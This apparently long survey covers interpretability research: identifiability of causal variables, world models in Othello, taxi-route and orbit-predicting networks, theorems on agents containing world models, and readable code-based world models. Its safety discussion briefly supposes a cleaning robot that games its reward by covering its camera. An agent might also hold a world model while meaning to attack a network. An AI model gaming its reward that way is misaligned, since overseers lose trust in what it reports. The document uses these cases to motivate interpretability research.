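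BERT, with about 110 million parameters, is the largest language model in these training experiments. Related work replaces the hand-written causal model with another neural network. *Causal Distillation for Language Models* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2022) does this for distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. *CAuSE* (2025) uses the same idea to train a system that explains classifiers of images and text. If the original network is opaque, matching its internals doesn't make the new network readable.

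Recent work on larger language models mostly leaves the weights unchanged. In *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) and *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026), training changes only the map that locates a variable or feature, as in distributed alignment search. Cost may be one reason, but a more basic obstacle is that nobody can write down a causal model for most of what a language model does.

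### Two descriptions of the same rectangles

Causal representation learning starts without a causal model and tries to recover the hidden variables *z* that produced the data, using only examples of the observations x = g(z).

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. Suppose a factory makes rectangles whose width z₁ and height z₂, measured on a logarithmic scale, vary independently. Each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating the two variables by 45 degrees gives

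u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2
u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

The first is overall size and the second is elongation. Each has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so they are also independent normal variables. A factory that set size and elongation at random would produce the same collection of rectangles. A learner therefore cannot work out which pair the factory sets from unlabelled data, however much it has.

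Rotation works because a normal distribution looks the same from every angle. A rotation would be detectable for other distributions, such as a uniform one, but Locatello and colleagues show that more complicated transformations can still mix the variables without changing their distribution. The theorem applies whenever there are at least two independent continuous variables and no restriction on how they produce the data.

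Particular methods might still succeed if their inductive biases suit the data. To check, the researchers trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the known factors. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random start. Without labels, the researchers could not calculate any score that reliably identified the good models.

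### Information that breaks the tie

Extra information can distinguish width and height from size and elongation:

| What the learner sees | Width and height | Size and elongation |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled rectangles | Covariance 0 | Covariance 0 |
| An intervention that raises width by 1 | Change of (1, 0) | Change of (0.71, −0.71) |
| A second factory where width has variance 4 | Covariance 0 | Covariance −1.5 |

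The intervention changes one variable in the correct description but changes both size and elongation in the other. The second factory is a new environment, where the causes vary differently but produce rectangles in the same way. A learner that assumes the causes are independent in both factories can reject size and elongation, because they are correlated in the second. If both variances had risen to 4, the learner could not have used the new environment to tell the two descriptions apart.

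Paired observations can work even if nobody records what changed. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts. For example, a "pretty pink round matte frame" and an "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in appeal, colour and texture, but not in shape or object. The method subtracts one text's activation from the other's and describes the difference using as few concept changes as possible. Mixing the true concepts would increase the average number of changes, so the sparsest description separates them.

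This works only if any two concepts sometimes change separately. If every pink object in the data were also matte and every grey one metallic, no method could separate colour from texture by comparing pairs. The proof also assumes that the language model stores concepts linearly and has at least as many dimensions as there are changing concepts.

Even then, the method recovers the concepts but not their order or scale. It may return colour as its third variable or its thirtieth, in arbitrary units and with the sign reversed. Methods for non-linear data may also stretch or compress each variable unevenly.

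### From theory to language models

Most methods of this kind can handle only dozens or hundreds of concepts, whereas a language model may need thousands or tens of thousands, according to *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Their method reaches that scale by assuming that everything is linear. Each concept's activation is a weighted sum of concepts at earlier tokens and other concepts at the same token, plus independent noise, and training uses an L1 penalty to keep these connections sparse. The noise can't be normally distributed; if it were, the rotation problem would return. Song and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data of realistic size and applied it to activations from real language models.

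The guarantee requires an invertible linear map between concepts and activations, which rules out superposition. Song and colleagues acknowledge that language models are non-linear and present the linear version as a starting point. Joshi and colleagues partly avoid the problem because only the concepts that change within pairs have to fit into the available dimensions. They report that their method often outperformed ordinary sparse autoencoders and some steering methods that need labelled data. However, their proof sets the limit on sparsity to the true average number of changes per pair, which nobody knows for real text.

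According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), the practical question is whether such assumptions hold when people use the method. A proof can't establish whether they do, and a recovered concept still needs testing with interventions, just as a probe's result does.

### A cause without a name

Suppose a method correctly recovers width and height, but the person using it thinks in terms of size and elongation. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) describes this kind of mismatch by imagining that the person has a knob for each of their own concepts and watches the machine's variables while turning the knobs. The person can transfer a concept's name to a variable if no other concept's knob affects that variable and turning the concept's own knob always moves it in the same direction. The "size" and "elongation"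 knobs each change both width and height, so neither variable can take the name "size".

A variable that depends on only one concept can still be hard to interpret. If a variable represented sizes 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 1, 4 and 2, it would depend on size alone, but a person changing its value would have trouble recognising it as size. Recovering the true causes up to order and scale rules out such scrambling, but it doesn't ensure that those causes are concepts anyone has. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a ripe apple, whose appearance results from biological processes that most people don't understand. People describe the apple as red, but redness is not one of those causes. The right vocabulary also differs between people, such as doctors and patients.

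Researchers can reduce the mismatch by choosing data that vary in the ways people care about. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* notes that a sparse shift autoencoder provably recovers a human concept such as sentiment if the pairs it is given reflect changes in that concept and the method's assumptions hold. Researchers still have to work out which recovered variable is sentiment.

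## Do networks learn world models, and does finding one explain them?

A variable that has no human name is hard to interpret, even if a proof guarantees that it is a real cause. Researchers can avoid this problem by looking inside a network for a representation of something people already know how to describe, such as the position on a game board. They call this representation a world model, though in research on agents the term usually means a model that predicts the results of actions, while in interpretability it may mean one that only represents the current state of the world.

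### Two routes to the same board

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) defines the second kind. For a network that lists the legal next moves in noughts and crosses, the world *w* is the game as two people play it. An observation function α turns the game into data, here the list of squares the players chose. The first part of the network, f₁, turns the data into activations, and the rest, f₂, turns the activations into the output. The simpler model *M* is the board, with each square marked as a cross, a nought or empty.

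A person can get the board by looking at the game, which is a function φ. The other route is to record the moves, run the first part of the network and apply a read-out *g* to the activations. The network contains a world model if both routes give the same board for every game:

φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))).

Both φ and *g* have to be simple. Usually *g* is linear and φ is something a person can work out. Without this restriction, the read-out could do the computation itself, as the non-linear maps did in Sutter and colleagues' experiments.

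The definition also excludes two trivial cases. A world model counts as "learned" only if no function as simple as the probe can compute it from the input data. Noughts and crosses fails this condition. Suppose the input is a set of 81 switches, one for each square at each turn. A square holds a cross exactly when one of its switches for turns 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 is on, and adding up five switches is a linear calculation. A linear probe could therefore find a perfect board in the network because the board was already in the input. The same doubt affects a well-known finding that language models represent places on a linear map, because, as Li and colleagues point out, counts of which words occur together already contain a rough map.

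A world model is "emergent" only if a simple function can't compute it from the output either. For example, the legal moves in noughts and crosses are the empty squares until someone wins, so finding a record of the empty squares inside a network that lists legal moves wouldn't be surprising.

Even a learned and emergent model might have no effect on the output. A model is causally complete if some function φ₂ gives the network's output from the model alone, so that for any activations *z*,

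f₂(z) = φ₂(g(z)).

Anyone who knows the board can then predict the output, including after an edit to the board. This condition is demanding, and for general-purpose systems Li and colleagues expect at most world models that determine one aspect of the output, and only for some inputs.

Their definition concerns a network's internals, not its accuracy. A program could play noughts and crosses perfectly using a lookup table of every possible sequence of moves, but they see little use in saying it has a model of the game.

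### A board learned from moves alone

In Othello, two players place discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who owns each square.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. It saw only the names of the squares, not the board or the rules. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. When the researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from training, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network can't simply have memorised games.

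A non-linear probe read the state of each square from the network's activations with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for an untrained network. The researchers then edited the activations until the probe's output changed for one square. If the network used this representation of the board, its predictions should match the legal moves on the edited board. The edits reduced the average number of mismatches from 2.68 to 0.12. For positions that no legal game can reach, they reduced it from 2.59 to 0.06.

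Linear probes seemed to fail, with error rates above 20%. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the researchers had trained the probes on the wrong labels. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. Suppose it stores +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". A black disc is then +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is, so no linear probe can read "black" from that number. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy, up from 75% with colours. Adding a single vector at each layer was then enough to edit the network's representation of the board.

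*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extended the earlier Othello work to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

### One board, many local rules

Finding the board in the network splits the problem into explaining how the network computes the board from the moves and how it computes the legal moves from the board. A programmer would write a short procedure for each, but *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, found that the network uses a much less tidy collection of heuristics.

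When a player has just moved to A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty, one of the network's rules shifts its representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards belonging to that player. This is often but not always right, and later layers correct the mistakes. The report counted 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. Individual neurons in three of the later layers detected about three-quarters of these patterns almost perfectly. Other neurons responded mainly to how far the game had progressed, which helps predict legal moves because corner squares are rarely legal early on.

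The report concluded that the network probably has no single compact algorithm, though its evidence didn't rule one out. Readers replied that a collection of local rules may be how a transformer implements an algorithm. Working out the board one move at a time can take 60 steps, but the network has only eight layers, so it has to do many local checks at once. The local rules might still amount to one algorithm if a short description could generate them all.

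Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, measured how much of the network such rules cover. They fitted a small decision tree to each neuron, using the state of the board and the latest move. In the best-explained layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The researchers then removed the neurons linked to one pattern that makes a move legal. Outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions where that pattern made it legal, but in only 8% where another pattern did. Removing the neurons therefore had more effect where the move depended on their pattern, as expected if the rules are right, but in most of those positions other parts of the network kept the probability from collapsing.

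The network's internal board doesn't fully account for its predicted moves either. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often settled on the right legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became correct. A simpler rule may be enough when few squares are empty. But editing the internal board in the second half of a game changed the predicted moves as expected, so the network seems to use both the board and shortcuts.

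### A street map with impossible streets

Accurate predictions are weak evidence of a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A move is legal unless the column is full. A program that ignores the game and picks a column at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

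They propose two stricter tests, called compression and distinction. For compression, the model should allow the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. For distinction, when two sequences lead to different states, the model should recognise which continuations are possible from one state but not the other.

They applied the tests to transformers trained on turn-by-turn directions between places in Manhattan, based on taxi records. The street map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Some models learned from shortest routes, others from shortest routes after random changes to the distances, and others from random walks. In the distinction test, precision is the share of the differences the model implies that are real, and recall is the share of real differences that it captures.

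| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | almost 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, altered distances | almost 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | almost 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

By the usual measures, all three models represent the taxi's location correctly, but even the best one treated two routes to the same place differently about half the time. This compression test is strict, because a single false difference between two routes fails the pair.

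The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's directions. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they added errors to correct directions at the model's error rate. The map drawn from those directions was much closer to the real one.

These flaws matter when a driver has to leave the planned route. The model trained on shortest routes produced valid directions 99% of the time. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, its success rate fell to 69%, and when they replaced 10%, it fell to 8%. The random-walk model still succeeded 97% of the time when they replaced half of its turns.

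The random-walk model was also trained on far more data, so the type of route may not be the only reason for its advantage. However, the model trained with altered distances was just as large and had ten times as many routes as the shortest-path model, but did no better. Random walks visit places that an efficient driver would avoid, which probably forces a model to learn more of the map.

Networks trained on Othello gave a similar result. The one trained on random games did well on the same tests, but one trained on championship games did badly and failed as soon as the researchers forced unusual moves. The best-known example of a learned world model therefore comes from unusually favourable training data.

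### Five laws of gravity

A network may track the state of the world in its original task without using that state to learn a new task. Vafa, Chang and colleagues test this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They train a network a little further on a small set of examples whose answers depend only on the state, then check how it generalises to other inputs.

They first trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the positions of planets in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. In Newton's theory, the force between a planet and its sun depends on their masses and the distance between them:

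F ∝ m₁m₂/r².

The researchers trained the network further to predict the size of this force, then used software to search for a formula that matched its predictions. They repeated the search on five different samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered the correct law every time.

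The five formulas don't necessarily mean that the network had learned five laws. The software always returns some formula, so it could also produce five different ones if the predictions followed no simple law. A network can also predict orbits without using forces, as Kepler did by fitting ellipses decades before Newton. The experiment is good evidence that the network didn't build on Newton's theory, but it doesn't rule out every other world model.

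Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure to how the network received its data. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, so at the start of training neighbouring bins were as unrelated as distant ones. After training, the best linear read-out of position from the tokens had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit looked like a fuzzy cloud. A network that represents distance this poorly can hardly use it to calculate a force.

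With ordinary continuous coordinates and some noise added during training, transformers learned to fit ellipses. To get Newton's approach, the researchers also limited how far back the network could look. Over a short time step,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

Gravity determines the acceleration from the current position, so two recent positions are enough to predict the next one. The network represented forces when given a short window of past positions, but fitted a curve to the whole orbit when given a long one. Both methods correctly predict the motion of an idealised planet, so good predictions could not show which one the network used. The result also shows an inductive bias determining what researchers find inside a network, although they had to know which bias to choose.

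Vafa and colleagues applied their test to Othello too. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained networks on a few labelled games. Two games that reach the same board should get the same prediction. A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 on this measure, and one starting from random weights scored 0.71. Earlier training improved the scores of four other architectures, but it made all five worse at telling different boards apart. They tended to treat boards alike if the same moves were legal on both.

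So someone who had found the board with a probe that reads it almost perfectly could still be wrong about how the network would generalise after further training.

### What capable agents must contain

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that some agents must have a world model, meaning one that predicts the results of actions. Their theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, and with fixed probabilities for what each action leads to. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state, always makes the same choice in the same situation, and, for every goal with up to *n* steps, has a chance of success at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

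Let *P* be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, and P̂ an estimate calculated from the agent's choices alone. The theorem guarantees an estimate with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If δ is 0.1 and *P* is 0.5, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of 101 steps. But for a rare event with a *P* of 0.01, the limit for 101 steps is 0.015, which is larger than *P*, so the agent could treat the event as impossible and still be within the limit.

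The proof works by offering the agent choices between two goals. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door 70% of the time. A robot must commit to one of two goals, that the door opens at most *k* times or that it opens more than *k* times, and then pull the lever ten times. A perfect robot chooses "more than *k*" when *k* is 6 and "at most *k*" when *k* is 7. By varying *k* and seeing where the choice changes, a researcher learns that the door opens about seven times in ten.

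In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method also worked for agents that failed completely at some goals, provided they did well on average. The researchers prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action needs no world model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to worlds that agents can only partly observe and to agents whose choices can be random.

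In 2024, Richens and Everitt proved a related theorem about agents that adapt to changes in their environment instead of new goals. If an agent can adapt to a large enough set of changes, it must have learned a causal model. For example, a heater and its indicator light may always switch on together, and an agent pursuing goals in that one environment only needs to know that they coincide. If someone might disconnect the light, the agent also needs to know that the heater controls the light and not the reverse.

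Neither theorem makes a network readable. The 2025 method uses only the agent's choices, not its activations, so it can't locate the world model inside the network or show that the agent uses it to plan. A table listing the right action for every situation and goal would satisfy the theorem, though it has no world model by Li and colleagues' definition. The method also returns only a list of probabilities for states that the researcher has already defined, and even the small experiment involves 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities. This list could help check a plan's likely consequences, but it wouldn't explain how the agent chose the plan.

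### The same board, different aims

A world model shows what information a network represents, which can be enough to predict the effect of an edit, but not what the network uses that information to achieve. Li and colleagues compared their two Othello networks by editing one square of the internal board at a time and measuring how much the probability of the preferred move changed. In the network trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as they would to someone playing to win. Both networks represent the board, so researchers can find this difference only by studying how each network uses that representation.

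Richens and colleagues describe the same gap more generally. Together, a world model and a goal determine which actions are best, but a world model alone is compatible with any goal. An operator who found an accurate model of a company's computer network inside an AI agent would not know from that alone whether the agent meant to repair the network or attack it.

Some researchers take a world model as evidence that a network understands its subject. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a crow that has only overheard games of Othello but keeps calling out legal moves. Anyone who found a record of the board at its perch would conclude that the crow was following the game. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) also cites the Othello network as a system that has learned a hidden model of its domain.

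In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) argue that world models are not enough for human-like understanding. For example, someone can check that each step of a mathematical proof follows from the last without grasping why the proof works. Gupta and Pruthi argue that a model of states and transitions captures only the checking. Reviewers objected that this argument depends on a narrow definition of a world model, since a richer one could include abstract ideas. Gupta and Pruthi reply that if any idea can count as part of a world model, no evidence could show that a system lacks one.

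The reviewers have a point, because a world model need not be limited to physical states. But the reply is right that anyone making the broader claim has to specify in advance what the model contains and which observation would count against it. The Othello board meets that standard because researchers can edit a square and see whether the predicted moves change. Nobody has proposed a comparable test for whether a network grasps why a proof works.

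## Can a system be built around a world model that people can read?

Nobody designed the Othello network to represent the board, so researchers had to look for a representation and then check that the network used it. Developers can instead build a system with a separate component that predicts what will happen next. People can see that component's predictions whether it is a neural network or a computer program, but they can read the rules behind them only if it is a program. Some researchers hope to produce a readable model of large parts of the world, though nobody has built one.

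### Predictions without readable rules

Dreamer is a family of agents that learn a neural world model from experience. Suppose a robot of this type is driving towards a door. An encoder turns the camera image into a code *z*, and a transition network τ updates a running memory *s* using that code and the robot's action *a*. Challagundla, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *One Lens, Many Worlds*, write the update as

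s_{t+1} = τ(s_t, z_t, a_t).

The model can also predict the next code from its memory, without a new image. It can repeat this step to predict a whole sequence of events. A planner can then compare the rewards the model predicts for different actions. Dreamer instead uses the predicted sequences to train a policy, the network that chooses actions.

Joint-embedding models also predict codes, but they don't need a way to turn a code back into an image. I-JEPA, for example, predicts the codes of hidden parts of a picture from the visible parts. It has no actions or rewards, so it can't plan by itself, but TD-MPC2 includes both.

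The codes are as hard to interpret as any other activations, but a separate predictor helps with diagnosis. *DREAMer-VXS* (2025), which applies the design to vehicles exploring unfamiliar places, points out that developers can tell a bad world model from a bad policy. If a robot hits a door that the world model predicted would open, the model was wrong, whereas if the model predicted the crash and the robot drove on, the policy was at fault. Developers can't make this comparison with a network that goes straight from images to actions.

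Developers can also measure surprise, the gap between the code the model expected and the code it got:

surprise = D_KL(code after seeing the image ‖ code predicted from memory).

If the encoder assigns a probability of 100% to the door being open and the model had given this 90%, the surprise is −ln 0.9, or about 0.1. If the model had given it 10%, the surprise is about 2.3. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) traces false predictions mainly to situations with little training data. Collecting more data where errors seemed likely let a model adapt to new environments with as few as 50 real trajectories.

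Dreamer's decoder turns its predicted codes into images, but the policy acts on the codes themselves, which may contain information the images leave out. Joint-embedding models often produce no images, and *TACIT* (2026) calls such representations opaque without extensive probing. *TACIT*'s own model turns an image of a maze into an image of its solution, and every intermediate state is also an image. But a person watching the solution appear still can't see how the network computes it.

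Probing has had some success. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Xinyu Zhang, 2026) studied two world models trained on the video games Breakout and Pong. Linear probes recovered object positions and the score from the models' activations, and shifting the activations along the probes' directions changed the models' predictions accordingly.

Researchers have usually had to rewrite such tests for each type of model. WorldModelLens, which Challagundla and colleagues released in June 2026, gives the models a common interface. Each model must supply four functions, which encode an observation, advance the state, set the initial state and sample a code. Decoders, reward predictors and policies are optional. A researcher can replay a recorded episode with one activation changed and see how the model's predictions change. For the robot, this could test whether a direction that seems to represent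 "door open" causes the model to predict that the robot will get through.

The only full demonstration so far is on I-JEPA. Challagundla and colleagues compared how much attention its predictor gave each part of an image with a gradient-based estimate of that part's influence. The two rankings were essentially unrelated in three of four layers and agreed modestly in the other. They conclude that attention is often a poor guide to what causes a prediction. They may be right, but the gradient method also only estimates influence, and removing parts of the image would be a more direct test.

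Leaving the tool attached but inactive slowed I-JEPA by 12%, and recording every activation made it almost seven times slower. The software is at an early stage, and it reimplements some other models without loading their published weights.

### Rules written as code

A language model can write a world model as a program. People can then read, run and test the code without understanding the language model, which remains opaque. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) surveys such programs, from simulated websites to the rules of board games, and notes that people can replay and verify them independently.

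In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) had GPT-4 write a Python program that predicts the next state and the reward. The system checks the program against the agent's recorded moves and has GPT-4 repair any errors. The program must also be optimistic, meaning that a planner can find some way to reach a reward under the program's rules. If the plan fails in the real environment, the system uses the failure as evidence for the next repair.

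In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the agent wrote a working model in code from its first 50 actions. The code also worked on levels with more boxes, though the planner couldn't solve levels with five or more. A language model that chose each move itself solved only 15% of basic levels. Writing the code cost about $15 in GPT-4 usage, after which the agent could act without calling the language model again. GPT-4 had probably read about Sokoban, so the 50 actions were not its only source of knowledge.

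WorldCoder assumes that the same action always has the same result. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, drop this assumption and replace the single program with hundreds of small ones. One of their rules for the game Montezuma's Revenge says that if the player is touching a conveyor belt and presses nothing, the player's sideways velocity becomes −1. The system turns each rule into a probability distribution that peaks at the value it predicts, then multiplies the distributions together:

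p(value) ∝ Π_i p_i(value)^θ_i,

where θ_i is the weight of rule *i*. A rule that doesn't apply treats all values as equally likely and so has no effect.

Suppose the language model also proposes a false rule, that a belt leaves the player standing still. With made-up probabilities and three possible velocities:

| Velocity | True rule | False rule | Both weights 1 | Weights 2 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
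| −1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 47% | 97% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 47% | 1.5% |
| +1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 6% | 1.5% |

An algorithm adjusts the weights to make the recorded events as probable as possible. If the player always drifts left on belts, the false rule's weight falls towards zero. The system deletes any rule whose weight is below 0.01.

The system learned from fewer than 1,000 frames of each game and then played for at most 3,000 steps. In Montezuma's Revenge, it reached the first key in five of nine attempts. An ordinary learning agent never reached it, even after 20 million steps. In Pong, however, the system lost by about 12 points on average, while the ordinary agent won by 17 after 20 million steps.

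The model of Montezuma's Revenge had more than 4,000 lines of code. WorldCoder's had fewer than 100, but it let the player fly around the map and included bullets that don't exist. A reader could spot these errors in the code, but the shorter model was easier to read partly because it left out so much of the game. On random frames, the longer model predicted everything in the next frame correctly only 31% of the time, compared with 10% for WorldCoder's. The longer model's rules are also harder to use than their plain wording suggests, because an exact prediction requires combining all the rules that apply.

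*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) uses similar rules, each with a condition and an effect, to model a survival game in which monsters move partly at random. The agent explores for a single episode, without goals or rewards. It learns from each event by adjusting only the rules that apply to it. The resulting model beat a strong baseline on 16 of 23 test scenarios.

These programs are readable partly because people supplied the vocabulary. WorldCoder needs discrete symbols as input. Piriyakulkij and colleagues used software that extracts objects from the memory of Atari games, and had to correct it by hand for each game. Khan and colleagues rebuilt their game so that its full state was available as text. A robot with only a camera would need a neural network to name the objects, and that network's mistakes would affect every rule.

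More recent systems represent the world in code and use a neural network to draw it. In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent keeps the state of a visual world in a program. *MUNDO* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lets users edit gravity and friction in code and uses a video model for the appearance. People can read the physics in both cases, but the neural network might still draw something that the code doesn't contain.

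### Reading only the world model

The alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis argues in *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (2023) that people could make an advanced AI safe if they could read and edit its world model, even if its plans and goals stayed opaque. Training usually rewards things that are easy to measure. For example, a cleaning robot that earns a reward whenever its camera shows a tidy room might learn to cover the camera. If developers could find where the robot's world model represents whether the room is tidy, they could base the reward on that instead. They could also keep only the world model and train a new policy or hand-write a search procedure to use it.

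Ruthenis gives two main reasons to expect a readable world model. One is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that useful high-level concepts are features of the world and not just of human minds, so different learners should converge on them. Suppose several thermometers hang in a room. Their readings x₁ to x_n rise and fall together, but once someone knows the temperature Λ, only their separate errors remain:

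P(x₁, …, x_n | Λ) = P(x₁ | Λ) × … × P(x_n | Λ).

The temperature is also redundant, because a person can still estimate it if any one of the thermometers is removed. Anyone who wants to predict the readings efficiently has a reason to represent the temperature, whatever they call it.

The other reason is that many parts of an AI would have to use the same world model. A planner might need any of the model's concepts, so all of them should be in a consistent format, and someone who worked out the format could read them all. The Othello network fits this description fairly well, since it records every square in the same format.

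Language models fit the idea of a unified world model less well. Ruthenis cites an experiment in which researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then described the tower as being in Rome, but didn't mention it when asked about Rome. Ruthenis suggests that researchers have not yet found the unified world model, or that only more capable systems need one. Either could be true, but the arguments for them are theoretical, and the experiment is still evidence against a unified model in existing systems.

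### Compressing the world into a program

In 2025, Ruthenis proposed producing a readable world model without an agent attached. *Research Agenda: Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* (2025) makes the case roughly as follows:

1. People understand complicated things in small steps, such as a body in terms of organs and organs in terms of cells. This works only because the world itself has such layers.
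2. The shortest complete description of the world would have the same layers, because it would state each shared fact once. If 1,000 trees have 100 details each and 90 are common to all, this takes 10,090 details instead of 100,000.
3. If a compression process measures length in Python, its output has to start from terms that programmers know. It might find a better language for describing the world, but it would have to define that language in Python, and the cheapest definition would be a chain of simple steps. A neural network would be an expensive definition, because every weight adds to the length.
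4. Earlier attempts to learn by searching through symbolic structures failed because the search was too hard. The new process could work in some other way, as long as its output is symbolic.

The third step is the weakest. Short code can be very hard to follow. Ruthenis expects some of this but hopes that regularisation and practical work will fix it. Also, no general algorithm can find the shortest description of a dataset, so any real process would have to use an approximation, which might include an opaque shortcut that the shortest description would not.

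No such system exists. Ruthenis considers the theory of learning abstractions well developed, but has not yet formalised how a system would recognise the same abstraction in different data. Work on dividing raw data into suitable examples has barely begun. The agenda's optimistic estimate for the whole project was three to five years.

In 2023, a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, proposed starting from small systems instead. Each module would have one known function, and the system would compute with something people can read directly, such as a graph of concepts, so no second AI would be needed to translate. Researchers would predict what the system would learn and how quickly, and if they were wrong, they would return to the theory before enlarging it. This is a demanding test of understanding, but the team offered guidelines, not a working system.

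### Would a large model stay readable?

The most obvious objection is that a detailed model of the world has to be messy. Ruthenis replies that people can understand their own world models. That is only partly true, since most people can recognise a friend's face but can't explain how. Ruthenis accepts that some human concepts may rest on intuition, and would be satisfied with a model as understandable as a person's own.

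People can also divide the world in ways that can't be derived from one another, such as grouping a population by nationality or by profession. One critic argued that an AI might therefore learn several concepts that each roughly match a human one, and that its training would affect which ones it learned. Ruthenis conceded that this could be a problem for "human values" but expected more concrete concepts to be safe. Another critic pointed out that even a strong form of the hypothesis covers only concepts that have a natural abstraction, that the AI learns faithfully, and that people can understand. "Tree" and "dog" probably meet these conditions, but the proposal's more ambitious uses need concepts that are much less certain to meet them.

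A researcher who works on program induction, the automatic writing of programs from examples, objected that the agenda would need a revolution in that field. Ruthenis answered that a different approach can make a hard problem much easier, just as cars made it easier to travel faster than a horse. The researcher remained unconvinced because the public description doesn't explain what the new approach is.

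### Symbols used for something else

Familiar symbols in a model may not represent what its developers intended. Suppose developers write a chemistry simulation and have an algorithm search for a starting arrangement of atoms and a rule for reading off predictions that together reproduce everything a camera has recorded. They hope to find diamonds in the model by looking for carbon atoms in the right pattern. But the algorithm could arrange the simulated atoms into a computer that predicts the camera's images more efficiently. The predictions would be correct, and each symbol would still stand for an atom in the simulation, but those atoms would not correspond to atoms in the real world.

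This resembles leakage in concept bottlenecks, where a score carries information that its name doesn't suggest. One defence is to restrict the model so that it can't express the unintended solution, just as an additive model can't express interactions. Another is to look for concepts shared by many different models that fit the data, since an unintended solution in one model is unlikely to appear in all of them.

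PoE-World's rules leave little room for such tricks because each rule changes one named property of one type of object, and the system compares the result with the observed value. A large model of the world would need many variables that nobody can observe directly, so the system could not check them this way.

### A readable model with an unreadable policy

Developers can still pair a readable world model with a policy whose own computation is unreadable. Piriyakulkij and colleagues did this by training an ordinary neural policy inside their model of Pong. When they then trained it in the real game, it did better than random play within about 200,000 steps, while a policy trained only in the real game took about a million.

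A hand-written planner, as Ruthenis suggests, avoids the problem. WorldCoder and PoE-World already use one on a small scale, and a person can check which outcomes the planner predicted and why it chose one of them. But there can be too many action sequences to search. Reaching the first reward in Montezuma's Revenge takes at least 100 actions with eight choices each, which allows about 2 × 10⁹⁰ sequences. PoE-World needed an extra planner that first chooses a route between objects, such as from a platform to a ladder.

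A trained policy avoids most of this search when it acts, which makes it attractive for larger problems. An operator could still test the policy inside the readable model. This could reveal a dangerous action before the agent takes it, but only in situations that the operator thinks to test and the model predicts correctly.

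## How are neural networks made to behave more like humans?

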